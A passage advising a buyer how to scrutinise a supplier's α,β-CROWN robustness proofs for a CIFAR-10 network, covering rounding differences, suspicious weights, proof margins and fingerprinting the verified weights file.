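She should then ask how the supplier ran the verifier and consider how she will run the network. α,β-CROWN can compute in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but neither setting guarantees that its proofs hold for a program that rounds differently. Because the weights come from someone else, she should check them for very large constants that cancel, and ask for proofs with a margin well above the possible rounding error. SoundnessBench found no false proofs on plain convolutional networks like this one, but no independent program has checked these 3,549 proofs.

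Finally, she should ask for a fingerprint of the verified weights file, because an update would invalidate every proof. A more accurate advertisement would read: "For this weights file, α,β-CROWN proved that 3,549 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct class under any change of at most 8/255 per colour value, assuming exact arithmetic."
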